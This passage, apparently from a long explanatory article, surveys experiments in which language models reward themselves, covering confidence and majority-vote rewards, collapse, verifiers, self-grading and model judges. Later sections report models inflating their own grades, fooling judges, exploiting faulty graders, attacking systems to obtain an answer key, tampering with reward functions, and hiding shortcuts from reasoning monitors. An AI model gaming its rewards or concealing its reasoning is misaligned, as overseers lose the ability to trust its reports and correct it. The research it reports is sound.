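Once the mother has gone, two safeguards preserve what the child learned. The child's own reward can't change the scores, and the child may choose only actions that score at least ½, if there are any. Multiplying each action's score by its value to the child would be too weak a safeguard. Suppose ignoring a thirsty person scores 0.2 and is worth 100 to the child, while bringing water scores 1 and is worth 10. The child would then ignore the person, because 20 is more than 10, but the ½ threshold rules that out. In tests that combined the water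 world with a second one about what to say, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

The child's choice of situations caused a problem in the mother's training. When her lessons covered mainly what the child currently did, her error appeared to be about one in a million, but over all possible situations and actions it was between 13% and 27%. Having her also judge actions the child hadn't chosen removed the gap.

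The guarantees hold for a finite world that Balogh specified in advance, with 27 kinds of situation, and they concern care rather than general competence. They also depend on the safeguards staying in place, and Balogh has no general result on whether a child that could switch them off would keep them.

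## Experiments in which language models reward themselves

The agents in the caregiver experiment could manage without a teacher only after one had taught them. A pretrained language model has already learned from text, and its confidence in an answer is some guide to whether the answer is right. Since 2025, researchers have tried to use that confidence as a reward, so that a model can practise on problems without an answer key.

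### Two rewards that need no answer key

Most of these methods keep the usual group training, in which a model writes several answers to one problem and those that score above the group's average become more likely. But they calculate the score with a fixed formula that uses only the model's probabilities or the other answers in the group.

Intuitor, a method from 2025, rewards confidence. At each point in an answer, the model has a probability *pᵢ* for every token *i* in its vocabulary of *V* tokens. *Self-certainty* measures how far these probabilities are from all being equal:

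*c* = −(1/*V*) Σ ln(*V* *pᵢ*).

The reward is the average of *c* over the whole answer. With a vocabulary of three words, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a self-certainty of 0.07, and probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.93. Other methods reward low entropy, which has much the same effect. Neither self-certainty nor entropy depends on which word has the probability of 0.9, so a confident wrong answer gets the same reward as an equally confident right one.

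TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning, rewards agreement. It takes a vote among the *N* answers to a problem and sets

*r*(*y*) = 1 if answer *y* matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times, and the right answer is 12. The table shows two possible votes and how strongly training pushes the probability of each answer up or down after subtracting the average reward.

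| | Answers of 12 (right) | Answers of 10 | Answers of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right majority | 5 votes, +0.375 each | 2 votes, −0.625 each | 1 vote, −0.625 |
| Wrong majority | 3 votes, −0.5 each | 4 votes, +0.5 each | 1 vote, −0.5 |

In the second vote, training makes the three right answers less likely. Only one of the eight rewards, the 0 for answering 14, is what an answer key would have given. Problems with a popular wrong answer do the most harm. A wrong majority does less harm when the model is just guessing. If two answers are 10, the other six are all different, and all eight are wrong, six of the eight rewards are correct.

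The model can't set its own reward under either method, but it influences the reward because the formula depends on its confidence or its answers. By the data processing inequality, such a reward can't add information about the right answers. Any improvement has to come from better use of the information the model already contains.

### Why the first favourite wins

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that, in the long run, training by voting makes a model more certain of what it already tended to answer, right or wrong. They call this effect *sharpening*.

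Their analysis includes a penalty, of strength *β*, for moving away from the model's previous probabilities. If the majority answer has probability *p*, the policy that best balances the reward against the penalty gives it the probability

*p*′ = *p* e^(1/*β*) / (*p* e^(1/*β*) + 1 − *p*).

In the vote with a wrong majority, half of the answers are 10. Suppose e^(1/*β*) is 2, so that each full round doubles the odds of answering 10. Over four rounds, the probability of that answer rises from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94, while the probability of the right answer falls from 0.375 to 0.04. A real training step changes the probabilities by only part of what a full round would.

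According to the theorem, the probability of the majority answer approaches 1, and its distance from 1 eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. Different ways of reaching that answer keep their relative probabilities. The proof relies heavily on the assumptions that the majority answer never changes and that every step makes at least some minimum progress towards it.

He and colleagues checked them on four problems, using 1,024 answers per step to make the vote reliable. The majority answer never changed, and its share of the answers rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to more than 98% after 50 steps. They only sketch a proof for other internal rewards, and they say self-certainty needs a separate analysis.

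They also used a confidence reward to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on 25 problems one at a time. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more certain of its original answer.

The theorem applies to one problem at a time, but a model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one can change its answer to another. He et al. picked six problems on which the most rewarded answer was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. Its answers to two other problems still went from wrong to right.

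This may explain a result that sharpening alone can't. He and colleagues used TTRL on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. Before training, a majority vote over 1,024 answers was right on 37.3% of the problems for one Qwen model and 50.8% for a larger one. After training, the models' single answers were right 48.9% and 68.1% of the time. If training had only taught the models to repeat their original majority answers, their scores would have stopped at about the level of the vote. Some of the gain may be recall, because Qwen models may have seen competition problems during pretraining.

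### The rise and the fall

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with the true answers. They tested both versions on three sets of competition problems. At first, the model trained on votes did at least as well as the one trained on true answers. With more training, its answers agreed with one another more and more often, but fewer of them were right.

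All five internal rewards that they compared followed this pattern, but they failed in different ways:

- *Majority voting and self-certainty* declined slowly and hadn't collapsed after one pass through the problems.
- *The probability of the whole answer* made answers too short. This reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so if each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003.
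- *Two entropy rewards* made the model repeat itself. They average over the tokens, and repeated text is easy to predict, so padding an answer with it raises the average.

Better settings delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Taking the vote over more answers per problem identifies the model's favourite answer more reliably, but training collapsed sooner, within 220 steps with 16 answers and within 180 with 32. Runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the problems. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings they had found, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes.

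In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while its accuracy on test problems fell from 73.4% to zero. In one example, when asked to list the divisors of 284, the model worked out that 284/2 = 142, then repeatedly listed and checked the divisors but left out 142. Its self-certainty on this problem was higher than it had been at the model's best point in training.

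Sharpening doesn't fully explain a fall in accuracy to zero. If the majority answer to each problem never changed, accuracy would settle at the share of problems on which the first majority was right. To reach zero, the model must switch to wrong answers on those problems. Because it uses the same weights for every problem, it can make every vote unanimous by giving the same answer to all of them. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues saw a model do roughly this in 2025.

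### What predicts the collapse

He and colleagues define the *model collapse step* as the point at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those an answer key would give. By then, for nearly every problem, almost all of the model's answers are the same wrong answer. Seven models from three families, trained with settings chosen to speed up the process, reached this point after 14 to 195 steps.

The models that lasted longer also improved more when He and colleagues trained them on true answers. They say this is because both kinds of training depend on how well a model's confidence matched its correctness at the start. Seven models is a small sample, but the test could be useful because it needs no answer key and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training on true answers.

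Larger models weren't reliably more stable, and the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights stayed stable for longer than the one with 4 billion. Earlier training mattered more than size. A plain Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights collapsed by step 200. Another model of that size had learned from worked solutions by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so it had received a great deal of outside information before it began to reward itself. More than 80% of its rewards were correct throughout the run.

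### Why a few problems are safer than many

The number of problems also matters. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. It stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 and always collapsed with 512.

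Their explanation is that a model can become certain of 32 answers without changing much else, whereas becoming certain of thousands changes how it answers everything. Their measurements fit this. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its original probabilities as the one trained on 32. Internal rewards are therefore more suitable for *test-time training*, in which a model practises on the problems it has to solve, without their answers. On a set of 40 competition problems, the model improved and stayed at the higher level.

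He and colleagues also trained the model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, every majority answer was still wrong, yet the model's scores on two other sets of problems had risen. It can't have learned how to solve problems from rewards given only for wrong answers.

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its score on 500 standard problems rose by about 21 points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by about 29 points. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, often gained nothing from random rewards. So for some models, much of the early gain comes from practice that brings out an existing ability. An experiment that reports only such a gain is weak evidence that a model has taught itself anything.

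### Programs instead of sums

Internal rewards might work differently for programming. Two correct programs rarely look the same, so it is hard to take a vote among a model's answers without running them. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four confidence rewards. They used the model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and trained it on 6,753 programming problems. For comparison, they trained another copy with rewards based on running its programs on test cases.

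With one of the entropy rewards, the model reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, after 30 steps, compared with 15.4% by step 100 when trained with test cases. But every confidence reward then stopped helping or made the model worse, and with self-certainty its score had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. With the confidence rewards, the average answer shrank from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer by step 100, while the copy trained with test cases still wrote about 5,300. The same model had held up well under majority voting on mathematics, so a good starting point doesn't protect a model from every internal reward.

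Jin and colleagues compared the model's confidence in correct and incorrect programs. Training with self-certainty as the reward had raised both, so confidence had become a worse guide to correctness and a less useful reward.

Confidence rewards could still replace test cases early in training. Jin and colleagues took models trained on self-certainty and trained them for 40 more steps with test cases. The model switched at step 50 reached 15.1%, about as good as training with test cases from the start, but the one switched at step 105 reached only 12.0%.

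They also tried test-time training on 279 programming problems, which is between the set sizes that He and colleagues had found safe and unsafe. The small set slowed the damage, and answers began to get shorter only around step 70, but performance still declined.

### A more selective reward

Lu and colleagues suspected that Intuitor fails partly because it averages over the whole answer, so that very confident passages hide doubtful ones. Their method, SIF, works as follows:

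1. It ranks the tokens of each answer from most to least certain and takes the average certainty at ten places along this ranking.
2. One answer beats another only if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten places.
3. An answer gets a reward of 1 only if it beats at least three-quarters of the other answers to the same problem.
4. Training ignores very short answers, and skips a problem if all the remaining answers get the same reward.

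The table shows average scores on 12 sets of mathematics and science problems. For Intuitor and for training on true answers, Lu and colleagues used the version of the model that did best on test problems during training. For SIF they used the last version, which made the comparison harder for SIF.

| Model | Before | Intuitor | SIF | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
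| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

So the decline isn't inevitable within the length of these runs. On both Qwen models, SIF did better than training on the true answers, but this doesn't mean that the model's confidence contains more information than an answer key. On one set of school word problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 33% to between 76% and 80% with each of five internal rewards, and to 78% with true answers. It could apparently solve most of these problems already, and almost any practice made it do so more reliably. The Llama model gained only 1.5 points from SIF, and more from true answers.

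SIF may also decline eventually. Its test-time runs lasted 80 steps, while the most stable run by He and colleagues took about 1,000 steps to collapse. Steps in different experiments aren't strictly comparable, though. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only small models and a fairly small training set.

### Models that write their own questions

R-Zero, a method from 2025, also does without a supply of problems. Two copies of a pretrained model take different roles. The Questioner writes problems, and the Solver answers each of them several times and learns from a majority vote. If *s* is the share of the Solver's answers that match the majority, the Questioner's reward is

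1 − 2|*s* − ½|,

minus a penalty for writing many similar questions. With eight answers, the Questioner gets 1 if four agree, 0.5 if six agree and 0 if all eight agree. It therefore learns to write problems that are difficult for the Solver but not hopeless.

Wang and colleagues ran such a loop for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4, then fell to 38.3% by round 8 and 28.9% by round 15. They describe this as a run of R-Zero in their opening analysis, but in later tables and notes they attribute these figures to a simpler loop that compared answers with the true ones. There they report that R-Zero itself peaked later, at 48.7% in round 9, and fell less, to 44.3% in round 15.

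The fall in the simpler loop is more surprising if it did use true answers, because it had an outside signal all along. The model's solutions became less varied. In round 4, at least one of eight attempts was right on 75.4% of the problems, but by round 15 this had fallen to 55.6%. The average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. An outside check that rejects wrong answers doesn't stop a model from settling on fewer and fewer ways of finding right ones.

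To detect the decline early, Wang and colleagues measure how much of each round's text is new. They train a separate small language model on the text from round *t* − 1 and compute the *learnable information gain*,

*C*ₜ = (its average loss on round *t*) − (its average loss on round *t* − 1).

If the small model's loss per token is 0.80 on the old text and 0.95 on the new text, the gain is 0.15. If the two rounds contain the same kind of text, the gain is zero. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a small model that fits the old text perfectly, the gain equals the divergence between the two rounds' distributions plus the change in entropy.

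Their rule, which needs no answer key, is to stop once the gain has been below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. They applied it afterwards to six kinds of self-training, including R-Zero and the simpler loop. Stopping by the rule gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds and 47.2% for the best rounds chosen in hindsight.

The gain measures only how novel the text is. A new kind of nonsense would also be hard for the small model to predict. A positive gain is therefore compatible with the limit that Wang and colleagues proved for closed loops, because new text needn't contain new information about the right answers. The rule works in these experiments because the loops stopped producing novel text shortly before they began to do harm.

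Wang and colleagues also used the gain during training, giving more weight to questions and answers that differed from the previous round's. Together with the stopping rule, this weighting raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven sets of mathematics problems from 42.6 to 53.6, compared with 48.9 for R-Zero. After the loop stopped, they added problems from public collections without the solutions, and the average rose another 2.1 points. Outside questions can therefore help even without answers.

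### What the models start with

All of these systems depend on human input. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, and most of the knowledge in that data came from people. Intuitor, TTRL and SIF also use problems that people wrote, and TTRL needs a program that can extract the final answer from a piece of text. R-Zero writes its own problems, but its designers supply its instructions and its rule for what makes a good question. Researchers also often use an answer key to choose which version of the model to keep. If a method's accuracy rises and then falls during training, that choice can determine whether the method succeeds.

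*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, distinguishes between removing people from the daily work of training and removing everything people have contributed. It considers human aims, starting data, tools and independent checks essential even when nobody grades individual answers. It also warns that as feedback relies less on independent evidence, it becomes easier to exploit and its errors become more likely to match the model's own.

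The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a system could become intelligent using only internal rewards. They test whether a model that has already learned a lot from outside can improve further by itself. It often can for a while, particularly when its confidence reliably indicates whether its answers are correct. This is weak evidence against the information claim.

### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

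A model can get a better signal from itself when checking an answer is easier than finding one. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5. Finding it may take several attempts, but checking it takes two steps of arithmetic.

They trained Qwen3 models on 4,000 such puzzles. Each model wrote a solution, then answered a second prompt that asked whether the solution was correct, and its verdict became the reward. These models solved more puzzles than models trained on an entropy reward. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, apparently because the model had learned to write solutions that it wrongly accepted. The verdicts' accuracy then recovered, with more than half of the rewards correct, while the share of puzzles the model correctly solved kept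 rising.

The model being trained gives the verdict, so He and colleagues are generous in classing this reward as external. The model cannot control arithmetic, which determines whether the verdict is right. It also has to be competent enough to apply the rules. An untuned model learned with only one of two checking prompts. A version of the same model already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%.

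A *verifier* removes this weakness. It is a procedure, such as running a program or checking a formal proof, that tests an answer and that the policy can't alter. Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines a verifier with a model that writes its own problems:

1. The model writes a short Python program and an input for it.
2. The computer runs the program and records the output.
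3. The model then has to work out one of the three parts from the others. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives the output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. The computer runs the code again to check the answer, and the result becomes the reward.

The model also gets a reward for setting useful problems. The reward is the share of attempts that fail, or 0 if every attempt fails. A problem solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. The starting example could be as simple as a program that returns its input unchanged.

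Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen programming model with 7 billion weights in this way. Its average on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code, and its overall average rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The setup resembles AlphaZero's, with the rules of Python in place of those of a board game. The model chooses its own problems and so has a lot of influence over its training, but it can't control what a program outputs.

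A verifier doesn't guarantee lasting progress. When Wang and colleagues ran Absolute Zero for 15 rounds, accuracy rose to 48.3% in round 9 and then fell to 41.6%. It isn't clear whether this run still used the code runner, because they write that they gave every method in their comparison the same checking procedure, and their own method uses a majority vote. Some of the gain from training on verified answers may also be sharpening. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that such training mainly made models more likely to find solutions they could already produce if they tried often enough.

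Jin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same model on the same programming problems with and without a verifier. After 80 steps, with room for long answers, the model trained with test cases solved 17.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems at the first attempt, while models trained with the two best confidence rewards solved 14.0% and 14.7%. The gap then widened as the models trained on confidence got worse.

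Mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly. In the programming language Lean, each step has to follow from the previous ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks that it does. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system described in *Nature* in 2025, began with a model that had learned from text, code and human-written proofs. Another language model translated about a million problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof searched for proofs or disproofs of these statements and trained on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted.

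At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It kept learning during the attempt by generating many variations of each difficult problem and training on those it could prove, which took up to three days per problem.

If the translating model changed the meaning of a problem, AlphaProof could still learn from proving the altered statement, because Lean checks the proof of whatever statement it receives. Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended, so people translated the olympiad problems by hand.

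## Learners that can set or influence their own grade

AlphaProof can't change how Lean checks its proofs. David Africa and Hans Ting tested the opposite arrangement, in which a language model grades its own answers and then trains on those grades. They proved that such a model earns the most reward by always giving itself full marks. They measured both the grades and the accuracy of the answers to see whether the model would learn to do this in training.

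### A model that writes its own grade

The experiment in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. Africa and Ting compared three conditions.

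| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside grade |
| Honest | Yes | Outside grade |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

When Llama summarised articles and trained on its own grades, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When it trained on outside grades, its accuracy was about 0.20.

Models are often overconfident, and asking a model to grade itself might change its answers. The "honest" condition separates these effects from the effect of controlling the reward. It used the same prompts as the self-grading condition and differed only in the source of the reward, which did not depend on the model's grades. On summaries, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55 in the honest condition and about 0.92 in the self-grading condition, so control over the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the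 inflation. On arithmetic and film reviews, grades in the honest condition were about right or too low.

Some of the 0.55 may come from the scale used for the outside grade. That grade was ROUGE, which measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Good summaries of news articles often score below 0.5 because there are many ways to summarise the same article, so a model that gave a good summary a high grade would look overconfident.

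The training method probably explains why self-grading lowered accuracy on summaries. Each update changed the probabilities of both the answer and the grade. If the model gave a poor summary a grade of 1 while the running average was still below 1, training made both that grade and the poor summary more likely. The reward did not favour good summaries, so summary quality could drift.

Africa and Ting found the most inflation on summaries and suggest that ambiguous tasks make manipulation more attractive. Part of the difference between tasks arises because a grade can't exceed 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly and always gives itself full marks inflates its grades by only 0.20, which is about what they found for reviews.

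Mistral was an exception on arithmetic, where it inflated its grades but still got 75% of the sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat solving the task and inflating the grade as two sources of reward that add up. But correct sums earned no reward in this condition, so a simpler explanation is that Mistral could already add single digits and could keep doing so while giving itself high grades.

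The experiment's main limit as a test of the control claim is that both models had learned from enormous amounts of text before they could influence their rewards. It shows that self-grading can stop a competent model from improving at a task, but it doesn't show how a beginner would develop. It also covers only two models and three simple tasks, and the models could manipulate their rewards only by writing a higher number.

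### When a model judges the answer

Developers more often use a model as a judge. The policy writes an answer, the judge assesses it, and the assessment becomes the reward. The policy can't choose the assessment, but it has partial control because it can learn to write answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers according to written principles, and its choices help to train the policy, which is the model that is learning. People choose the principles and the policy can't edit them, but a model still has to decide whether an answer follows them. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues let a Llama model with 70 billion weights judge its own answers, and each version's judgments were used to train the next. Over two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 10% to 20%. However, another version of GPT-4 decided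 which answers won, and model judges tend to favour longer answers. The Llama model's answers had more than doubled in length.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, checked the results against an answer key. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. After the model wrote a solution, the same model read it together with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was

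*r* = ln *P*(Yes),

where *P*(Yes) is the probability that the model gave to answering "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run that used the answer key throughout.

Much of this gain was probably ability the model already had, since Qwen models improve on such problems with almost any practice. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training long after the gains had levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions were full of empty assurances that the answer was correct, or repeated the final answer over and over, and the judge rewarded them.

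A larger study, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), didn't find even a temporary gain. Zhou made Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems with little reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The model wrote four answers to each training problem and judged them itself. Zhou then trained it to favor the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. On test problems, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%.

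Zhou also trained the model on true correctness instead of its own verdicts. The judge didn't become more lenient this time, so the inflation came from using its verdicts as the reward. Even with correct feedback, accuracy rose by only about three points, so the judge's mistakes had prevented little learning in this setting. Rentschler and Roberts' model had much more room to improve with its existing abilities.

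The gap between the judge's approval and true accuracy has the same ceiling as grade inflation. Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

approval − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*.

If *a* is 0.20, *f* is 0.90 and *m* is 0.05, the gap is 0.72 − 0.01 = 0.71. The gap can never exceed 1 − *a*, so a model that is usually right has fewer chances to mislead its judge. When Zhou let the model reason fully, its accuracy before training was 84% and the gap after training was only about 9 points.

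The inflation doesn't always occur in short runs either. It appeared in three of five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. It was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, which judged its own answers more strictly from the start.

### Frozen judges and judges that change

A judge that trains along with the policy could lower its standards, which freezing it might prevent. Rentschler and Roberts compared a judge that changed with the policy to a frozen copy of the original model and found little difference in accuracy.

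Zhou's measurements suggest why. A frozen copy of the original model accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. The copy hadn't changed, so the wrong answers must have become more convincing. They had also become shorter on average, and looked well organised but contained arithmetic mistakes. A policy can therefore still learn to make mistakes that a frozen judge doesn't detect.

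It matters more whether training acts directly on the grade. Rentschler and Roberts' updates changed the probabilities of the words in the solution, and affected the judge only because it shared the same weights. Africa and Ting's updates also acted on the grade, so they pushed the model directly towards giving high grades.

A judge can drift even when nothing rewards high grades. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own previous verdicts. It had to infer what a user wanted from the conversation, without written criteria. The answers it judged stayed the same, but it accepted fewer of them every round until it rejected nearly all of them. Each round of criticism looked reasonable by itself, so the drift was hard to notice from inside the training loop. Fixed written criteria would have given the researchers something to compare the verdicts with, although a model would still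 have had to interpret them.

### Making a judge harder to fool

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four models from different developers, and training still collapsed in the same way. Zhou tried a stricter rule, under which Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to accept an answer. Before training, they separately accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of the wrong answers in one run. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted

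0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76 = 24%

of them. They actually accepted 44%, and 55% after the policy had trained against the Qwen judge alone. When Zhou trained the policy against all three, a larger judge that had played no part in training was also fooled more often.

Giving the judge a few known answers helps much more. When Rentschler and Roberts gave it the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable in long runs. With 1%, accuracy declined slightly. They think the known answers keep the judge's standard of correctness from drifting.

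The logarithm in their reward may also help explain why so few are enough. If an empty assurance raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.999 on an ordinary problem, the reward increases by only 0.009. On a problem where the judge can see the correct answer, a wrong solution might get a "Yes" with probability 0.01 instead of 0.99, which lowers the reward by 4.6, about 500 times as much as the assurance raised it.

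A judge without an answer key can also do better if it solves the problem before considering the policy's answer. Zhou told a judge to recompute each answer and reject it when uncertain, but the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted only about 1%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. A judge that has already written down its own answer accepts a wrong one only if it independently makes the same mistake.

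This method works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, the smallest judge became easier to fool when it wrote its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare exactly, so it is hard to apply to essays or advice.

Judges that reason before giving a verdict may be safer for tasks without exact answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges without written reasoning learned to exploit them severely. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored higher with a separate, stronger judge, improving slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But the stronger judge was another language model, and Zhou's results show that answers can become more convincing to several models at once without becoming better.

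*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. A judge scores the predictions, and the model can learn to raise its score by inserting praise for its own prediction without making the prediction more accurate. Part of the reward was therefore based on fixed rules that compare the prediction with what actually happened, so praise does not affect that part.

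### Faulty graders in commercial training

Developers of large commercial models use thousands of tasks and graders, and some graders are faulty. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed how its models came to take harmful actions while pursuing narrow tasks. The company also disclosed problems in its reinforcement learning. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview began writing comments to an imagined reviewer during training in February, even on tasks that had no reviewer. It also added many warnings and qualifications because a reward meant to encourage honesty scored them higher. Anthropic returned to a version from three days earlier and changed the training tasks.

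By spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped changing them for about a month and reviewed them. More than 10% had some problem. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026) explains that the problem could be a broken task, a wrong setting, or a grader that the model could exploit. Some reviewers had added to the trouble by dismissing real problems as false alarms.

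The model was still learning in February, but it had learned something about its graders that its developers didn't want it to learn, such as that qualifications earn higher grades. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a simpler case from a video game. An agent got a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. It became competent at moving through the level, and its reward during training couldn't reveal that it had learned the wrong goal.

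In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) then deliberately exaggerated the problem by training a large Claude model on 80 real training tasks with graders it could exploit. The model learned to exploit them, and this behaviour carried over to new situations. In simulations it attacked computer systems to get an answer key, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks. The trained model appeared to behave well where there was no obvious grader.

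These attacks required long sequences of skilled actions, so training on exploitable rewards had not left the model incompetent. But the model was already highly capable when the experiment began, and the published findings cover its behavior, not how much it learned compared with a model that had reliable graders.

Exploiting a grader doesn't always have such wide effects. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b learned to exploit graders without becoming severely misaligned in other ways. The training tasks in that paper were probably less realistic than Anthropic's. The results could differ because of the tasks, the models or the models' earlier training.

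Recent commercial models exploit graders less often, at least in tests. The security start-up Gray Swan tested models in 25 situations where they could pass a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports exploit rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and above 10% for models from several other developers. These figures describe finished models, so they don't show how often the models exploited graders while learning.

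### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is taking shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes the results of a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, making that reasoning part of what the grader scored. The run didn't produce Argon or any other commercial model.

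According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during training. The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and training led it to write less about them.

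In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the penalized run. This doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, since the rest of the reward may have encouraged them anyway.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the run to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. They also report that Argon itself tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. According to passages thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google uses its monitors to find and fix faulty training tasks but avoids using their outputs as a training signal. The monitors stay useful partly because the model being trained isn't rewarded for satisfying them.

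### Why these reports can't settle the cause

Commercial models kept becoming more capable while some of their graders were exploitable, so learning doesn't require feedback that is completely beyond the policy's influence. This agrees with Everitt and colleagues' result that a learner can tolerate some corrupt feedback if enough of the rest is sound.

But the reports can't show whether the faulty graders slowed learning, or by how much. Nobody trained the same commercial model both with and without the faults. Developers also change the data, the tasks, the amount of computation and the training method at the same time, and they repair or reverse a run when they notice trouble. A model that learned a lot despite bad graders may have done so because of pretraining, the good graders or the people who intervened.

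The causes of a particular habit are also hard to identify. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses this problem by proposing a way to measure how strongly different training pressures make a trait more common. Comparisons like those with Google's second run and the earlier version of Anthropic's model are more informative than a report on a finished model, but each changes only one part of training. Anthropic does not treat exploitable graders as the only cause of its models' misconduct.

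### Models that help to train their successors

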